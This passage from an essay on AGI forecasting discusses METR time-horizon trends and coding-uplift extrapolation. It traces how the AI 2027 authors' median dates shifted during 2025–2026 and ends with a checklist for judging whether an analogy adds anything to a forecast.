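The forecaster can therefore move the date by three or four years without disputing any measurement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon needed to automate an AI company's programming from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

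Errors in the measurements matter less than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling, this shifts a forecast date by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

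All the dates in the table are for programming, so using them to forecast AGI takes another judgment. METR explains that its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The times are also closer to what a new hire would need than to what an experienced employee who already knows the project would need.

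Lifland and colleagues looked for a measure with a clearer endpoint and chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo's figures were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months. But companies know their current uplift mainly from surveys of their own staff, and if the true figure in August 2026 was 1.2, the date would be about a year later.

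### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

The best-known forecast based on such trends is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that describes month by month how AI might overtake people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance, were later. Many readers missed the difference, and news articles later exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians.

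The forecasts had still moved a long way. The table gives the median dates of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This requires more ability than the definition used here but sets no limit on cost.

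| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Events explain only part of this. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model moved its median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's contribution to AI research. The shift back to earlier dates in April 2026 owed more to events, since new models had stayed on the faster trend and coding tools had become much more useful. FutureSearch saw the same news and moved its date for superhuman programmers by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

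In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues tried three methods for forecasting when coding would be automated, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The methods gave similar answers, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

Less than three months later the dates jumped again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated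 that AI's contribution alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of their model.

In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50 percent chance that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By 10 November all the authors expected this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They saw a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

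Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind this revision, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their new dates may still be right. But within twenty months, a careful group working from measured trends moved its median years later and then years earlier. Anyone who quotes such a forecast should therefore give its range and the date it was made.

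### Signs that a comparison is doing no work

A comparison probably adds nothing to a forecast if any of these is true:

- The conclusion would survive swapping the case for its opposite. Someone who says "AGI is like fusion, so governments should fund it" would probably draw the same conclusion from the atomic bomb.
- No date, rate or amount follows from it.
- The shared feature is a reputation, such as a history of broken promises, and has no bearing on how long the work takes.
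- The speaker offers one case and can't say which others they considered.
- The speaker can't name an observation, with a deadline, that would make them give it up.
- Deleting the comparison would leave the forecast unchanged, because the number came from somewhere else.
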